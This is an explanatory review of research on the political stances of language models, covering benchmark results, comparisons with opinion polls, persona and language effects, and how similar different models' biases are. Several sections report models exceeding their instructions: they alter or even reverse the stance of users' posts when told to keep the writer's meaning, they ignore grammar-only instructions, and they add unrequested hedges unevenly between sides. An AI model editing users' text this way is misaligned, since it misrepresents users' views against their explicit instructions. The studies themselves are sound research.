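The death penalty is one of those eight issues. Democrats on iSideWith score −0.04, meaning about 48% support it and 52% oppose it. All six models score between −0.51 and −0.47, so they are 0.43 to 0.47 away from Democrats, well above the average distance. An April 2024 version of iSideWith's page shows American voters overall at 70% yes and 30% no, or +0.40, which is about 0.9 away from the models.

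Like the averages in the Swedish study, a score of −0.5 can result from different mixtures of texts. Half of a model's texts might oppose the death penalty while the rest are neutral, or three-quarters might oppose it while a quarter support it.

iSideWith's users choose to take part, so their answers may not represent voters in general. Here, though, other polls allow a check. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* gives results from July 2026 for a panel that represents the whole US adult population. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 51% favored the death penalty and 48% opposed it, for a score of +0.03. Among all adults the figures were 66% and 32%, or +0.34. Both are within 0.07 of the iSideWith scores, even though the surveys were about two years apart.

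The polling method makes a much bigger difference. In August 2020, Pew put its death penalty question to its panel, which answers mostly online, and asked it by phone at nearly the same time. Far fewer phone respondents said they favored the death penalty.

| Survey and question | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, online, August 2020: favor or oppose | −0.02 | +0.31 |
| Pew Research Center, phone, August 2020: favor or oppose | −0.31 | +0.08 |
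| Pew Research Center, online, July 2026: favor or oppose | +0.03 | +0.34 |
| Pew Research Center, online, July 2026: morally justified or wrong | +0.13 | +0.40 |

Gallup, which has long interviewed people by phone, also finds less support for the death penalty. Its *Americans Prefer Tempered Crime-Fighting Methods* reports that 32% of Democrats were in favor in October 2025. Their score would be −0.36 if all other Democrats were opposed, and higher if some were undecided. Miller (2026), *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, reports that Gallup found 49% of all adults in favor and 45% opposed in November 2026, the first time since 1971 that support had fallen below half.

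So the gap between the models and Democrats on this issue could be from about 0.1 to more than 0.5, depending on the poll. But in all of these polls, the models are more opposed than Democrats are. They are also more opposed than the liberal Democrats in Pew's 2026 survey, who scored −0.24.

The questions don't quite match either. iSideWith asks whether people support the death penalty, while IssueBench requests texts about its ethics, and a person could support a punishment while having moral doubts about it. The last row of the table suggests that this mismatch doesn't explain why the models look extreme. When Pew asked about morality, 55% of Democrats said the death penalty is justified for a crime like murder and 42% said it is wrong. Those answers are further from the models' stance than Democrats' answers about support.

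### What the 20 issues leave open

The survey figures for the other 19 issues may be less reliable than those for the death penalty. iSideWith describes its survey as open and opt-in rather than randomly sampled, and the very large number of responses doesn't correct for that. People who seek out a political quiz could be more partisan than other voters on some questions and typical on others. iSideWith also warns that it subtly alters the figures that automated scraping programs see. Röttger and colleagues don't say how they collected their figures, but such alterations would have to be large and all in one direction to account for a half-point gap between the parties.

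The comparison covers twenty issues, less than a tenth of IssueBench. They were included because iSideWith had a matching question, and they tend to be issues the American parties fight over. A model's average distance from Democrats could be quite different on issues like cryptocurrency or military drones, and some issues, such as the French Revolution, have no obvious Democratic position.

The comparison also covers only American parties. According to iSideWith, 97 countries have outlawed the death penalty, and in many of them a text against it probably wouldn't seem partisan. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, apply a similar test to American and Chinese issues and conclude that researchers need to measure political bias separately for each language and context.

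Even within the United States, a party's official positions can differ from its voters' views. The 2020 Democratic platform called for abolishing the federal death penalty, as iSideWith notes, but Democratic voters were about evenly split in Pew's online survey that year. Compared with the platform, the models' opposition to the death penalty would look fairly ordinary.

### Why closeness to Democrats doesn't show intent

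These distances measure only how similar two sets of answers are, so they can't show whether the developers set out to build Democratic chatbots. The answers could match because someone wanted them to, because both sets reflect the same sources, or because a general aim such as fairness happens to favor one party's position on many of the issues. Röttger and colleagues say that their results cannot determine the cause.

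Some of the details also fit poorly with a deliberate plan. A developer trying to copy Democratic voters would want a model split on the death penalty, but all six models oppose it. The model closest to Democrats, at 0.25, comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no obvious reason to promote an American party. This doesn't rule out intent, since DeepSeek's model could have picked up a slant that someone else deliberately put into its training text. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the instructions a company gave the people who graded its models' answers.

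## Do the stances persist when users ask for something else?

A default stance would matter less if users could easily override it. Röttger and colleagues tested this using IssueBench's positive and negative framings, which name a side. Under the same 50% rule as before, a model counted as complying with positive requests on an issue if at least half of its texts were "only pro" or at least half were "mostly pro".

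GPT-4o-mini complied most often. When asked, it consistently wrote favorable texts on 167 of the 212 issues and critical texts on 197. Two of the smallest models complied least often. Qwen-2.5-7B consistently wrote favorable texts on 122 issues, and OLMo-2-7B consistently wrote critical texts on 123, about 58% in each case. In the table, "other" covers issues where the model mostly refused, stayed neutral or took the opposite side, and "no majority" covers issues where no label reached half.

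| Model | Positive: complied | Positive: other | Positive: no majority | Negative: complied | Negative: other | Negative: no majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 24 | 60 | 167 | 4 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 139 | 16 | 57 | 163 | 0 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 122 | 13 | 77 | 128 | 3 | 81 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 133 | 20 | 59 | 147 | 4 | 61 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 138 | 18 | 56 | 152 | 2 | 58 |
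| OLMo-2-7B | 127 | 22 | 63 | 123 | 4 | 85 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 135 | 17 | 60 | 132 | 2 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 148 | 3 | 61 | 172 | 0 | 40 |
| Grok-3-mini | 147 | 15 | 50 | 150 | 1 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 167 | 12 | 33 | 197 | 0 | 15 |

The 58% figure makes the weaker models look less responsive to requests than they probably were. OLMo-2-7B failed the test on 89 issues when the request was negative, but on 85 of them it failed because no single label reached half of its texts. If 45% of its texts on an issue were "only con" and another 45% were "mostly con", it would have followed the request 90% of the time and still failed. Röttger and colleagues don't report these results with the two labels merged, so we can't tell how many of the 85 were like this and how many were mixtures of critical and neutral texts.

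Clear failures were much rarer. No model had more than 24 with positive requests or more than four with negative ones, and most were refusals. Many of these refusals probably came on the 25 issues about crime or hateful ideology, where a positive request means, for example, asking for a text about racism being good. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote against what it had been asked to praise on one issue. No other model did this, and no model consistently praised something it had been asked to criticize.

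### Hedging

Texts also became more one-sided when the request named a side. GPT-4o-mini's typical text was wholly favorable on 12 issues by default and on 90 with positive requests. It was wholly critical on 24 issues by default and on 111 with negative requests. On many other issues, the model took the requested side but briefly mentioned the opposing one, which Röttger and colleagues call hedging. It hedged consistently on 77 issues with positive requests and on 86 with negative ones.

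Other models hedged less evenly. Grok-3-mini hedged on 105 issues with positive requests and 58 with negative ones, and DeepSeek-v3 on 98 and 28. Some of this gap arises because the judge overused the "mostly pro" label. With critical texts, the judge more often made the opposite mistake, labeling 34 of 170 hedged texts "only con".

Röttger and colleagues treat hedging as a subtle form of distorted stance, because users get perspectives they didn't ask for. Whether hedging is a fault surely depends on what the user is writing. Many teachers would expect a persuasive essay to raise an objection and answer it, and a request for an essay about capitalism being good doesn't rule that out. The same objection could ruin a protest song or a campaign speech. IssueBench's templates include both kinds of writing, but the published counts don't separate them.

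Hedging also lets a reader who sees only one persuasive text on a subject know that another side exists. But this justifies hedging only if the model does it equally for both sides. Adding a caveat to every persuasive text, whichever side the user chose, would only show general caution, whereas adding caveats to essays against gender-inclusive language but not to essays in favor of it would help one side.

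### Arguing against a model's default

Two correlations suggest that models do treat the sides differently. For each issue, Röttger and colleagues know the share of a model's texts that got each label under each framing, so they can check whether these shares rise and fall together across issues. A correlation of 1 means that two shares rise together in a perfect linear relationship, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises in a perfect linear relationship.

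The share of "only pro" texts under the neutral framing had a correlation of 0.75 with the share under the positive framing. One would expect this, since a model that already praises something will readily praise it on request. The neutral "only pro" share had a correlation of −0.58 with the share of "only con" texts under the negative framing. The more the models favored something by default, the fewer wholly critical texts they wrote when asked to criticize it. The reverse held for things they opposed by default.

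Suppose one person asks for an essay in favor of reducing carbon emissions and another asks for an essay against it. Each will probably get the essay they asked for. But the models favor reducing emissions by default, so the second essay is more likely to concede something to the other side. Someone who reads both might conclude that the case for reducing emissions is stronger, even though part of the difference came from the model.

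The correlations are imperfect evidence for this. Squaring −0.58 gives about 0.34, so default stances account for roughly a third of the variation in wholly critical texts. Issues on which nearly everyone agrees also contribute to the correlation, because models never praise racism by default and readily condemn it on request. Röttger and colleagues don't report the correlation without those issues. Some things are also hard to attack without making a concession, and a human writer asked to argue against helping the homeless would probably make one too.

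### Editing posts that people wrote

When a user supplies the text as well as the opinion, a model has less room to express its own stance. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues tested whether bias persists in this case. They used nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. Eight are small or medium-sized models that anyone can download, and the ninth is OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The models improved social media posts that people had written about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. They also turned single-sentence arguments into posts about abortion and seven other topics, including gun control and the death penalty.

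The system prompt told the models to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". The user then made one of three neutral requests, such as "Improve the following post". Each model edited each text five times per request.

To measure an edit's effect, the researchers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). They used embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, they averaged the lists for human texts known to be in favor, and did the same for texts known to be against. A new text's score depends on which average its list is closer to. Five embedding models scored every text, and the final score is an average that gives more weight to the more accurate models. On human texts, this method picked the right side 87% of the time for posts and 90% for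 arguments.

The bias of one edit is the edited text's score minus the original's. In one example, someone writing as a feminist joked that wanting a better world "makes me ugly". Llama-3.1-8B changed the joke into a proud declaration about equality, and the score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, a bias of +0.261. A single increase could mean only that the model makes every opinion sound stronger, so the researchers used equal numbers of favorable and hostile posts. If a model only strengthened opinions, scores would rise for favorable posts and fall for hostile ones, and the average bias would be near zero.

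In the post-editing task, Gemma 3 12B's average bias was statistically significantly different from zero on all six topics, and so was the other models', except for a few combinations of model and topic. These averages exclude edits that reversed the original's stance, because the researchers assumed that users would notice and reject them. The researchers counted those reversals separately, and the counts show the direction of the models' bias most clearly.

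| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → in favor | Gemma 3 12B: in favor → against | gpt-5.6-luna: against → in favor | gpt-5.6-luna: in favor → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Abortion (posts) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
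| Marijuana legalization | 26.0% | 1.3% | 14.8% | 1.2% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Some of the reversals are startling, such as when Llama-3.1-8B turned a post with the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder" into one with the hashtag "ProChoice". Others look more like misreadings. One person mocked worries about melting ice with a sarcastic "SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, but Ministral took the sarcasm as sincere and produced a post calling for climate action.

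Most of the directions match what we would expect from IssueBench, including opposition to the death penalty. But politics can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's average bias favored both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Making a post more polished or engaging usually means removing insults and sarcasm, which tend to be more common in hostile posts. A model with no view of either politician could therefore make posts about both of them friendlier. The scoring method might exaggerate this, since a more cheerful tone could bring a text closer to the favorable average without changing the opinion expressed. No human readers checked the edited posts, which Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

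To check their method, they added a sentence to Gemma's system prompt that gave it a political outlook, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to the liberal equivalent. As the sentence became more conservative, the bias in favor of abortion shrank and then reversed, so the scores do respond to political slant.

### When stated opinions point the other way

A model's stated opinions only weakly predict how it edits someone else's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked five of the models to write a statement about each of the six topics, beginning with words like "I believe that", and scored the statements in the same way as the posts. The correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in editing bias.

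The models expressed favorable opinions of atheism when asked directly, but when they edited posts, they tended to make them less favorable to it. Llama-3.1-8B was given a post arguing that God is impossible because miracles are impossible, and its edited version suggested that calling miracles impossible limits God's power. Gemma 3 12B changed a claim that Jesus never existed into a tribute to his influence on history.

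Tsirtsis and colleagues don't explain the exception. One possibility is that the models were avoiding offense. They may soften attacks on religion but leave Bible verses alone, and some of the posts labeled "against atheism" are verses or expressions of faith that never mention atheists. This would fit the idea that training in kindness produces some issue biases. It would also explain how a model can speak well of atheism when asked about it but still tone down an atheist's post. The reversals in the table suggest that the pattern isn't universal, since gpt-5.6-luna moved slightly more posts toward atheism than away from it.

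### What could happen across a social network

Tsirtsis and colleagues also used mathematics and simulation, with no real users, to study what would happen if many people on a social network edited their posts with the same language model. Each simulated person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions in the posts they see. The weight on the original opinion, λ, measures stubbornness. The language model pulls the opinion in each post toward a fixed point and keeps a share m of the original. In the simplest version, where everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, the final shift in average opinion equals the model's one-time bias multiplied by (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)). With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.6. The team then ran simulations on a network of about 80,000 Twitter accounts, using Gemma's actual edits to posts about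 abortion. When 60% of users had the model edit every post, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-time bias. The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because 8.9 is the largest figure from many settings and the simulated users never discount a post for sounding like AI.

### When the instruction is to change very little

Users who ask a model to "improve this post" invite changes, but models also change the meaning when asked only to correct the grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from a general revision to grammar corrections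 only.

The students' revisions made small changes in many different directions, while the models' made larger changes, mostly in the same direction. The models did this to a lesser extent even when told to fix only the grammar or make minimal edits. In one essay, a student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The new clause favors the cars, so it no longer supports the student's conclusion.

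It is less clear how often this happened. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the changes with embeddings, which reflect style as well as meaning. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns and used many more adjectives, which could shift an essay's embedding without altering its argument. The researchers report that the edits tended to make essays more supportive of self-driving cars, but they base this mainly on reading examples. Their results clearly show that models ignore an instruction to make minimal changes, but are weaker evidence that grammar corrections usually change which side an essay takes.

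In an experiment by the same team, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had no AI help, and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Roughly half of the AI group had it write much of their essay, and the share of neutral essays among them was 68.9% higher than among people without AI. But these heavy users chose to rely on it, and people with no firm opinion may be the most likely to let a chatbot write for them.

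Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 people in the UK for their opinions on political propositions, such as that the country should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. Each person rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used one of these to write a new paragraph, which the person could edit. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. They judged the writers' opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, when the writers had used AI.

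The two findings are compatible if the models were responding to different information. In the UK study, the model always received the writer's stance and argued forcefully for it. In the essay experiment, people could paste in just the question, and a model given only the question will often discuss both sides. This explanation is a guess, but IssueBench also shows models becoming more one-sided once the request names a side. Making opinions more extreme in both directions still distorts the writers' stances, and most of the UK writers said they wouldn't want it, but it isn't an issue bias because it doesn't favor either side.

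The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. In a follow-up with new writers, a warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on editing or preference.

Another follow-up tested a 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's stance. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had more success when they trained reward models on the readers' ratings, had the AI write several versions of each paragraph, and chose the one with the smallest predicted distortion. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, to 3.4 points. But writers preferred these paragraphs to their own only 49% of the time, down from 59%. The more accurate paragraphs also made the writers seem less confident and less clear, so companies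 competing for users have little reason to adopt this method.

### Which instructions shift a stance

Instructions to preserve an opinion seem to fail because they don't state the opinion. The model has to infer what the writer thinks, and its edit can look faithful even when it changes the text considerably. Instructions that name a side or a point of view work much better, as the positive and negative requests in IssueBench show.

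Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 24 issues, most of them international disputes such as who should control Kashmir. They began with a direct question, then tried four other prompting strategies: arguing briefly against the model's answer, giving arguments for both sides, reversing the wording of the question, and asking in a language of the countries involved. The models answered questions rather than writing essays, so the results may not carry over fully to writing assistance.

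In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, no strategy changed the model's answer. No model changed its answer on whether the Palestinians are oppressed or whether the 2017 blockade of Qatar was justified. The least stable model, Mistral-7B, changed its answer on 19 issues, and the most stable, Grok-3-mini, on five.

Alali and colleagues conclude that changing the language had the strongest effect, but the margin was small. Two models couldn't answer the translated questions. Among the other seven, switching languages changed 30 answers, an opposing argument changed 27, arguments for both sides changed 25 and reversed wording changed 15. The language test covered fewer issues, because only 18 involved a non-English-speaking society. But on seven of those, the team asked in two languages and counted a change if either answer differed, which made a change more likely. Some changes were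 probably noise, since rephrasing the direct question produced a different answer at least once in 42 of the 216 combinations.

The results for territorial disputes are more convincing than the totals. On issues between countries with different languages, the models reversed their answer between the two languages 36.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when the question was in Greek and with Türkiye when it was in Turkish. This may be weak evidence about debates over gender-inclusive language or carbon emissions, where the two sides usually share a language.

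Rewording alone has a smaller and less predictable effect. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that models' political judgments sometimes changed when researchers reworded a statement without changing its meaning, though negations and opposites had the strongest effects. A longer conversation doesn't necessarily weaken a stance. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models went through 20 four-stage role-play scenarios, and no model's average moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale from liberal to conservative.

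Giving the model a political identity has by far the largest effect. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 descriptions of political characters, from moderate to extreme, and put them in the system prompts of seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. The models then answered 70 multiple-choice questions in character. The character explained about 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% in social ones, while the model explained less than 3% of either.

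These percentages depend heavily on the study's design. Bućan and colleagues chose characters from across the political spectrum, so the characters were bound to explain much of the variation. Sakhawat and colleagues found that the choice of model matters far more than phrasing, but they kept the persona fixed, so the two results are compatible. A model's overall political position seems to change little with wording but a great deal with persona. The low figure for the choice of model also suggests that the models generally played the characters they were given, because a model that refused some of them would have raised it.

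Assigning a model an identity changes some stances more reliably than others. Debevc and colleagues told Gemma and Qwen models to answer as someone both left-wing and authoritarian. The models followed the left-wing half much more reliably than the authoritarian half, often giving libertarian answers to social questions. The experiment doesn't show whether this is a limit on what the models will express or a mismatch between the questionnaire's scoring and what they understand by "authoritarian left".

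A user who disagrees with a model's default should therefore state a side explicitly, and describing a point of view may help further. Asking the model to keep the meaning or only fix the grammar is much less effective. None of these studies tested telling the model to leave out the other side, which is the most direct way to stop hedging. That test would show whether users can turn hedging off or whether models hedge regardless.

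## How similar are the biases of different models?

GPT-4o-mini and OLMo-2-13B each favor 67 issues by default, but these could be different issues, so the matching totals don't show whether the models share biases. Röttger and colleagues therefore compared the models' stance distributions one issue at a time, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD).

### How the divergence works

Suppose someone flips a coin to choose between two models, has the chosen model write about AI regulation, and shows you only the stance label of the text. The JSD is how much you learn, on average, from the label about which model wrote the text. It is 0 if both models produce the same mix of labels, because you then learn nothing, and 1 if they have no labels in common, because you can then be certain which model it was.

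To calculate it, call the two stance distributions P and Q, and let M be their average, label by label. For each label, take its share p in P and its share m in M, and multiply p by log₂(p/m). The sum over all labels is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from M, or KL(P‖M). The JSD averages this with the same quantity for Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

For example, suppose one model's texts are 60% favorable and 40% opposed, and another's are 40% favorable and 60% opposed. The average is an even split, so KL(P‖M) = 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5), or about 0.029. The other half of the formula gives the same number, so the JSD is 0.029. If the second model split its texts evenly, the JSD would be 0.007.

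| Model A (favorable/opposed) | Model B (favorable/opposed) | JSD | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 50/50 | 0.007 | 55% |
| 60/40 | 40/60 | 0.029 | 60% |
| 80/20 | 20/80 | 0.278 | 80% |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 | 100% |

The last column shows how often you would correctly guess which of the two models produced a label after seeing only that label, compared with 50% for a blind guess. For small differences, the JSD grows with the square of the difference, so modest disagreements give very small values. A gap of 20 percentage points gives about four times the JSD of a gap of 10.

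### What IssueBench found

For each pair of models, Röttger and colleagues averaged the JSD over all 212 issues in the neutral framing. Models of different sizes from the same family had averages below 0.01, typically around 0.003. Even the least similar pair, DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen-2.5-14B, had an average just under 0.03. Results for the positive and negative framings were much the same, and the researchers call the biases "strikingly similar".

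The 0.03 seems to be the JSD itself. Some software reports the square root instead, and on that scale 0.03 would mean a far closer match. But when the team cut the number of templates from 1,000 to 250, the stance distributions moved by an average of 0.001. Random sampling should produce a JSD of roughly that size, while its square root would be about 0.03.

DeepSeek-v3 differed most from the other models, followed by Grok-3-mini. These are also the two models that the team tested eight months later, with one answer per prompt and with the randomness in the models' word choice turned off. Among the eight models from November 2024, the largest average was 0.02. The later models may have had slightly different biases, or the change in settings may have made them look different. (Whether models from 2026 are further apart is a question for the next section.)

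### How much disagreement could an average of 0.03 hide?

A low average JSD doesn't by itself show that two models take the same side. Two models that split 60/40 and 40/60 on an issue have a JSD of 0.029, so they could have opposite majorities on all 212 issues and still average less than 0.03. This can't have happened in IssueBench, because on many issues the models' texts are much more lopsided than 60/40.

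An average can also hide a few large disagreements. If two models matched perfectly on 206 issues and were complete opposites on the other six, their average would be 0.028. The average would be about the same if one model split 80/20 and the other 20/80 on as many as 22 issues, about a tenth of the total, and they matched perfectly on the rest.

A third problem makes the models look less similar than they are. The JSD treats the six labels as unrelated categories, so "only pro" is as far from "mostly pro" as it is from "only con". If two models write only favorable texts, and one adds a caveat to 40% of them while the other adds one to 60%, their JSD is 0.029. It would be the same if those texts had argued only the opposite side instead. Some of the measured difference between models probably comes from caveats like these. Grok-3-mini's typical text was wholly favorable on four issues and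 OLMo-2-13B's on 14, but the total numbers of issues they favored were much closer, at 59 and 67.

To look for large disagreements, Röttger and colleagues took the largest model from each of the six families and ranked the issues by the average JSD over all pairs of these models. They found clear differences on very few issues. This is better evidence of similarity than the overall average, because six complete reversals would have appeared at the top of the ranking.

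### What the judge's errors do to the comparison

The judge model's mistakes can also make the models look more alike than they are. If the judge makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates for every model, its errors can only reduce the expected JSD, because passing two distributions through the same noisy process can't make them easier to tell apart (the data-processing inequality).

The 900 answers that the lead author labeled by hand give a rough idea of how much the judge's errors shrink the measured differences between models. If two models wrote only favorable texts, one with 60% "only pro" and 40% "mostly pro" and the other with the reverse, their true JSD would be 0.029, but the judge's usual errors would reduce the measured value to about 0.012. If the models instead split 60/40 and 40/60 between "only pro" and "only con", the measured value would be about 0.028, almost the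 same as the true value. So the judge's errors could hide more than half of a difference in hedging, but very little of a difference in which side the models take.

The inequality doesn't hold if the judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the text. For example, the judge could misclassify one model's texts more often because of their unusual style, which would create a difference that isn't real. Röttger and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy for each model. By contrast, an error that favors one side of an issue would affect every model's texts on that issue and make the models look more alike.

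### Alike compared with what?

Because IssueBench includes no human writing, we can't tell how much of the similarity is specific to language models. A poem about domestic violence will be negative whoever writes it, and a report on the ethics of genetic engineering will usually discuss both sides. If the staff of six newspapers wrote from the same prompts, their results might also have a low JSD.

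On the scale from −1 to 1, the six models' scores are within 0.04 of each other on both the death penalty and same-sex marriage, whereas Democratic and Republican voters are more than 1.1 points apart on same-sex marriage. The models therefore look more like samples from one group of people than like individuals with their own politics. But this comparison covers only two issues, and the voters' scores weren't based on texts they wrote.

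Models from different companies usually take the same side on the same issue. This finding is well supported, because the judge rarely confuses the two sides and the ranking showed few exceptions. It is less clear that the models hedge to the same degree, and it is unknown whether they are more alike than human writers would be.

### Where models disagree

The top two issues in the ranking were about Chinese politics. Qwen and DeepSeek, the only two of the six model families from Chinese companies, often wrote neutral texts on internet restrictions in China, while the other models were clearly critical. On China's political system, Qwen and DeepSeek mostly wrote favorable texts and almost never critical ones, while the others were more negative, especially GPT-4o-mini.

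These exceptions show that IssueBench can detect disagreement between models. They may be rare partly because the issues came from English-language chats, whose users had no particular reason to ask about topics on which China and the West disagree.

Lim and Röttger looked for such topics. They collected 13,374 news articles, about half of them American reports about China and half Chinese reports about the United States. They chose 30 issues about each country from these articles, including gun violence in the United States and the treatment of Uyghurs in China. They combined the issues with 100 IssueBench templates and gave the resulting requests to two American and two Chinese models in English and Chinese.

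Each number in the table is the percentage of favorable texts minus the percentage of opposed texts, so a negative number means that more texts were opposed than favorable.

| Model | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.6 | +19.0 | −22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama-3.3 | +3.1 | +8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
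| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | +23.2 |
| Qwen-3 | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | +28.2 |

In both languages, the American models were more favorable than the Chinese models on the US issues. On the China issues, all four models were critical to a fairly similar degree when asked in English, but three of them, including GPT-4o-mini, were favorable on balance when asked in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini's English answers on these issues were closer to DeepSeek's English answers than to its own Chinese ones.

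Lim and Röttger compared the two effects by calculating the JSD between languages for models from the same country, and between American and Chinese models in the same language. The averages were 0.066 for language and 0.056 for country of origin. Both are about twice the largest average in IssueBench, though the numbers aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different issues, judges and numbers of templates. Language mattered more than country of origin for most of the China issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance and the country's handling of COVID-19, but less for most of the US issues. Country of origin still made a clear difference on some China issues. The Chinese models were more favorable or more neutral than the American models on Tibet, the Uyghurs and cyber-espionage.

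The effect of country of origin is the less certain of the two, because the study has only two models from each country. On the China issues in Chinese, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3 were 24 points apart, while GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were only 10 apart. The scores in the table are also imperfect measures of sympathy for a country, because one of the "US issues" is China's release of a report on human rights in the United States, and a text praising that report is unlikely to be pro-American.

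*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found similar differences in how models describe people. It analyzed the moral judgments in a range of models' descriptions of prominent political figures (3,991 of them, according to Röttger and colleagues) in the six official languages of the United Nations. These judgments differed between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model. The American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, and the Chinese models aimed at international users differed from those aimed at domestic users.

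IssueBench and the study that found differences among American models could both be right, although their results seem to conflict. Two models can both praise a progressive politician, one more warmly than the other, and a study of thousands of people can detect a small difference in warmth. IssueBench would usually give those two models the same label. The study's title also goes further than its evidence. A match between a model's judgments and its developer's region could come from the developer's views, the text available in that region, or the law there, and telling these apart requires evidence about training.

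A shared bias can also be hard to distinguish from a shared weakness. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from the United States, Europe and China on pairs of fictional war crimes and other violations of international law. The two versions in each pair differed only in which country was the aggressor and which was the victim. A judge model scored, from 0 to 15, how differently each model treated the two versions. All seven treated countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, less evenly than fictional countries and real ones with no recent conflict. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.11 for one of the Qwen models. But the scores don't measure which country a model favored, so two models with the same score could favor opposite countries.

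### Do models also resemble each other outside politics?

Models' shared issue biases may be part of a more general tendency to give similar answers, even to questions that have nothing to do with politics. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that this tendency exists. They chose 100 requests from real chats, each with many possible good answers, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They then used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

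The average similarity for each pair of models was between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a line of iPhone cases shared some phrases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success, though they come from the same company. When asked for a metaphor about time, models mostly answered that time is a river.

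Much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe that range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used answers shared by Jiang's team. They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models in the original study.

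Some of the similarity remains after this correction. Depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified different ideas, 20% or 32% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs did, even with a setting meant to increase variety. But the 61% figure is for answers from the same model, so it is better evidence of how much each model repeats itself than of how alike different models are.

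In the original study, Jiang and colleagues also compared models more directly. They found the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them, which averaged about eight. The average would be close to one if each model had its own distinctive answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. So the models overlap considerably but are still distinguishable. Nobody knows what the average would be for 25 human writers.

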